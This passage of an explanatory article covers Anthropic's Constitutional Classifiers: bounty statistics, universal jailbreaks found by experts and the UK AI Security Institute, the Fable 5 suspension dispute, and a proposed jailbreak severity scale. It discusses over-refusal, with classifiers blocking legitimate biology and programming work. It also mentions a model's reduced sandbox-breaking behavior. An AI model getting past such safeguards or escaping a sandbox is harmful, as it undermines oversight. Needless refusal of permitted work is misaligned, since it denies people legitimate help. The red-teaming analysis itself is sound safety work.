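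In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers.

### How the final system performed

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four systems, with compute use shown as a percentage of the older system's.

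| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
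| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Finding no universal jailbreak in the final system is weaker evidence than it sounds. If that system had been as easy to break as the oldest one, there would still have been about a 32% chance of finding none in 198,000 queries.

The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer ones would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. This assumes that the vulnerabilities were independent, which may be wrong if one person reported several versions of the same attack.

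Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It gave participants practice questions with grading rubrics and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks, which should have helped attackers and encouraged them to try harder. But it replaced four of the eight questions, and the new ones may have been harder.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary implies. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, which Anthropic called an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the older design in the table refused 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop came before the researchers changed the design. In addition, the 0.38% was the increase in Claude's refusals in a small sample, rather than the share of queries flagged.

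### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

A jailbreak may succeed and still leave the attacker with poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four answer choices each, while applying two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. The model's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would give about 25%.

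This is somewhat reassuring, especially about novices, who couldn't tell which answers the attack had degraded. The researchers were more worried by the gap between the two scores. If one disguise reduces the model's ability much less than another, attackers can probably find one that reduces it even less.

### What experts found outside the bounty

The bounty results understate what attackers could do. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also developed universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

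These results matter more for judging the risk from well-equipped groups than from a lone novice. A bounty participant paid by results may stop after a few evenings without success, while a government laboratory or criminal organisation can keep going.

Classifiers also protect only the conversations they run on. An Anthropic risk report of August 2026 disclosed a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 in which contractor chats ran without a blocking classifier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, as in the first bounty.

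### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. The dispute concerned cybersecurity safeguards, not chemical weapons.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones. They covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

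According to Anthropic, participants in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company added that government testers, outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total, also without finding one. It said someone would probably find one eventually.

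On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

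Anthropic disputed that this was serious. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company argued that if a narrow bypass were reason enough to recall a model, AI developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties, objected that the researchers had not needed a jailbreak. She told Lyons (2026), in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, that they had only asked the model to fix some code. Moussouris said she was the only outside expert to have read the research paper.

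The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It accepted that the Amazon researchers had got the model to do something this margin was meant to block, so it called the result a minor jailbreak. Someone concerned only with dangerous requests would see ordinary defensive work that the filters had no reason to stop.

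Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique anyway. The classifier stops it in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's own figures, but also interrupts routine programming more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also rejected a separate claim that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. As Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, the company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable and the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

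### A scale for how bad a jailbreak is

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's published draft applies only to cybersecurity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak's rating depends on four scores:

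- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can already detect the flaw.

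Universality, which decided who won the demo's largest prize, is only the second of these four scores. If Anthropic is right that other models could match what Fable did for the Amazon researchers, the researchers' finding would presumably rate CJS-0. That makes the scale convenient for Anthropic, but its principle is reasonable, since a jailbreak does little harm if it gives attackers only what they already have.

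### What the filters do now

The classifiers now guard models that Anthropic considers much more dangerous than the one in the demo. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic reaches a similar judgement in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and gave that model the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1.

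Both documents report no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards. This does not mean that nobody has found a universal one, because a jailbreak could work on many tasks and still fall short of critical if it was hard to use or gave attackers little that was new.

Over-refusal has remained a problem. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes how Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. Legitimate and dangerous research often look alike. Making a live vaccine, for instance, involves growing the organism it protects against.

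Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model's classifiers still block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research tasks. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers it. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply to use Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, but Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust.
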